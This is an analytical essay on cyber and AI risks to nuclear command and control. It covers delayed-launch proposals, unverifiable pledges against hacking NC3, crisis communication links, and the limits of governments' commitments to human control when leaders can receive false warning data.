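*Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) reports the work of a group of former officials, officers and experts convened by NTI. It concludes that no plausible improvement in cybersecurity would let leaders ignore the threat, and that longer decision times, possibly with changes in alert status, "may be the only way to compensate".

Time to check a warning is particularly useful against a faked attack. Officers can telephone a radar station within minutes, and if nothing has exploded after about half an hour, they know that a report of long-range missiles was false. But if the attack is real, a president who waits may lose the land-based missiles. Taking missiles off alert would remove the temptation to fire them quickly, though both sides might then race to put them back on alert in a crisis.

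The group also debated a proposal called "decide under attack". A president who heard of an incoming attack would order a response that took effect later, perhaps after ten hours, and perhaps only if others had confirmed the attack and identified the attacker. Supporters argued that this would let a president cancel the order after a false alarm but still guarantee retaliation after a real attack. Critics feared that a president would give a delayed order too easily, that it might be hard to reverse, or that news of it might leak and provoke an attack. If the president died before the order took effect, it might go ahead with no human able to reconsider it.

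Suppose a president would order an immediate launch after 2% of convincing false alarms, but a delayed launch after 50% of them because a delayed order seems reversible. The delayed order is safer only if attempts to cancel it fail less than 4% of the time. An intruder makes that harder to ensure, because the cancellation has to travel through the same network that may have produced the false alarm. Requiring a second order before launch would avoid this problem, but would give up the guarantee of retaliation that supporters of delayed launch want.

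AI could lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide how to respond to a warning. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, suggests in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that faster detection might give a president more time to make a prudent decision. NTI warns that AI could speed up events so much that people have to rely on it to keep pace. The result depends partly on whether commanders use the minutes they save to check the warning or to prepare a faster launch.

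### Could rivals promise not to hack each other's NC3?

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer want states to establish norms that restrict cyber operations against nuclear weapons systems, but accept that compliance would be difficult to verify. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count warheads, but malicious code is easy to copy and hide. A state would have to open its most secret networks to inspectors to show that it had none. Inspectors who searched a rival's NC3 for intruders would also learn how to break into it.

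States would therefore have to watch their own networks for violations. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is cheating, and that it has a 20% chance each year of detecting any cheating. After a year without finding anything, its estimate should fall only to 44%. After five such years, it should still be 25%, even if each year's search is independent. If the government does find an intruder, it may blame the wrong country.

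The pledge would also have to define what it bans. A ban on attacks alone would let spies keep the access they need for an attack, since spying and attacking use the same methods until the last step. A ban on all intrusions would be clearer, because any unauthorised access would break it, but governments would have to give up intelligence they value. Some of that intelligence may be calming, for example by showing that a rival is not preparing to fire. Systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces complicate both versions, because an intruder looking for secrets about conventional forces could break the pledge.

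Even an unverifiable pledge could give cautious officials a reason to refuse an operation, and might make leaders ask more questions before approving one. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer add that if states had such a norm, a victim might more readily assume that terrorists or other non-state hackers were responsible for an attack, which could prevent escalation. But a government that wanted to cheat could exploit that assumption to avoid blame.

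### The conflict with left-of-launch policy

A broad pledge not to interfere with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would rule out much of what the United States wants from non-kinetic left-of-launch operations. Disabling launch controls or blocking an order to fire means interfering with NC3, and the attacker usually has to gain access long before a crisis. The United States could still bomb launchers or sabotage missile factories, but it would have to give up the cyber operations meant to take effect just before a launch.

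A pledge that covered only early warning would be easier to reconcile with this policy. Stopping a missile does not require blinding the sensors its owner uses to detect incoming attacks, and a false alarm could provoke the launch that the operation was meant to prevent. Even this narrower pledge would be difficult to apply where warnings and launch orders pass through the same hubs.

The United States has reason to refuse a broader limit. Vaddi notes that it wants other countries to have stable second-strike forces in peacetime, but would want every advantage against those forces if a nuclear war began. He was explaining why the United States would not give up better ways to find submarines, but the same reasoning applies to hacking launch controls.

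The case for keeping the option is stronger against a small nuclear state such as North Korea. Such a state has few missiles, so stopping some of them might leave few enough for interceptors to handle. North Korea threatens pre-emptive nuclear war in its law, and without the cyber option, a president who expected a launch might have to choose between bombing the launchers and waiting. A cyber operation might prevent the launch without killing anyone. It would also be hard to trust Pyongyang to keep a promise of restraint made in return for giving up such operations.

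But a small state is also the most likely to panic if it finds an intruder. If an exploit works 90% of the time when the access is still open, and there is a 54% chance that it is, the operation stops about 49% of attempted launches. Having the exploit then reduces the risk of a nuclear strike only if it makes an attempted launch less than about twice as likely, whether because the small state panics or because American leaders take more risks. If the access were certain to be open, the exploit could make an attempted launch up to ten times as likely before it increased the risk of a strike.

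The United States could pledge to limit these operations against Russia and China but not North Korea. Russia and China would probably worry that tools kept for use against North Korea could also work against them, particularly since the executive order behind Golden Dome calls for defeating attacks by "peer" adversaries before launch. The pledge would be more credible if Washington narrowed that order first.

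### Crisis links that survive an attack

A government that finds an intruder or receives a strange warning may want to ask its rival for an explanation. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. Such notification requires a communication link that still works during the interference. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer list losing contact with foreign counterparts as one way a cyberattack could prevent leaders from calming a crisis.

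The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has a project called CATALINK that aims to use a "resilient global communications system" to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating, according to the description published alongside Cortino's *IST at STRATCOM* (2026) on its website. If a third country might be responsible for a cyberattack, a global system could be more useful than a line between two capitals because the victim could question several suspects at once.

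To be useful in a nuclear crisis, such a link should not depend on the networks under attack. It also needs a way to prove who is speaking, since AI can now imitate a leader's voice. Rivals would have to agree on the equipment and codes in peacetime, and each would want to be sure the other could not use the link to break into its network.

Governments could still lie over a perfect communications link. If a guilty government would deny an intrusion 95% of the time and an innocent one always would, a denial should lower a 50% suspicion of guilt only to 49%. Leaders would learn more from evidence that is hard to fake, such as an offer to move forces back to their bases while the other side watches.

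### What the promises of human control cover

Several governments have promised that people will control nuclear weapons, but the promises cover different things.

| Commitment | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear policy review, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | A policy, which a later president can change |
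| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Does not mention AI |
| US-China understanding, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nonbinding; does not mention warning or advice |
| US defence act for 2025 | Safeguards that AI should not compromise, including human action to carry out decisions | A statement of policy |
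| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of all NC3 | Not binding; no nuclear power voted for it |

The understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi took about two years of American effort. Vaddi considers it a success that both governments published the same sentence, but says "I wouldn't call it an agreement". Outsiders would need to know how each side's military uses AI to check that it is keeping its word, and both governments keep that secret.

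Official US policy has not weakened since then. Vaddi cites a Pentagon spokesperson under the current administration who said that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also thinks Congress went further than the other commitments by referring to "positive human actions". He reads this phrase as requiring personal involvement also from a commander to whom the president had delegated a nuclear decision. The United States has been less willing to include human control of nuclear decisions in international texts. Shanahan notes that a draft of the US declaration on the responsible military use of AI included it, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

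The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is the broadest of the five. It demands human control of NC3 and urges nuclear powers to publish policies that rule out AI starting a launch by itself. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that the other nuclear powers abstained.

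Britain and France both voted against the resolution even though its text quotes their policies with approval, so a vote against it did not imply support for automated launch. The American objections may have been broader. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation's complaint that a companion resolution on military AI risked creating "a global governance regime".

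The resolution put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also used a UN conference to call on nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control (Lederer 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### A human can still be deceived

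These commitments require people to take every critical action, but they don't require the information that reaches a leader to be true. If an intruder made satellites and radars both show an attack that wasn't happening, officers could report high confidence in it and the president could order a launch without breaking any of the commitments.

A ban on AI in NC3 would not solve this, because ordinary software can also display false data, and it would give up real benefits. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps analyse vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US official who helped shape the 2022 policy, told ChinaTalk that AI will greatly improve early warning and that only the decision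 to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. But the president's decision depends on that warning.

Shanahan worries that leaders may not know when AI has influenced what they are told. Analysts working far from any nuclear network might use a language model to help write an intelligence assessment, and part of it might later reach the president. An enemy could also use AI to fake a statement by a rival leader. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would give a president reason to be more careful, but it would not show whether the assessment was right.

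As a lieutenant in South Korea in the early 2000s, Schneider watched a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. An experienced colleague told her which sensors tended to malfunction and at what time of day, so she could ignore one doubtful track and still trust the rest. She told the Texas National Security Review that with today's many sensors she would have to believe everything or nothing. She also fears that AI systems designed to sound confident could make people too certain of manipulated data.

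She proposes several independent communication routes and extensive training so that operators know where their systems are vulnerable. Governments could also bar anyone from recommending a nuclear launch based on merged data without first checking the original reports from at least two kinds of sensor. Exercises could include convincing false attacks to test whether officers make those checks under time pressure.
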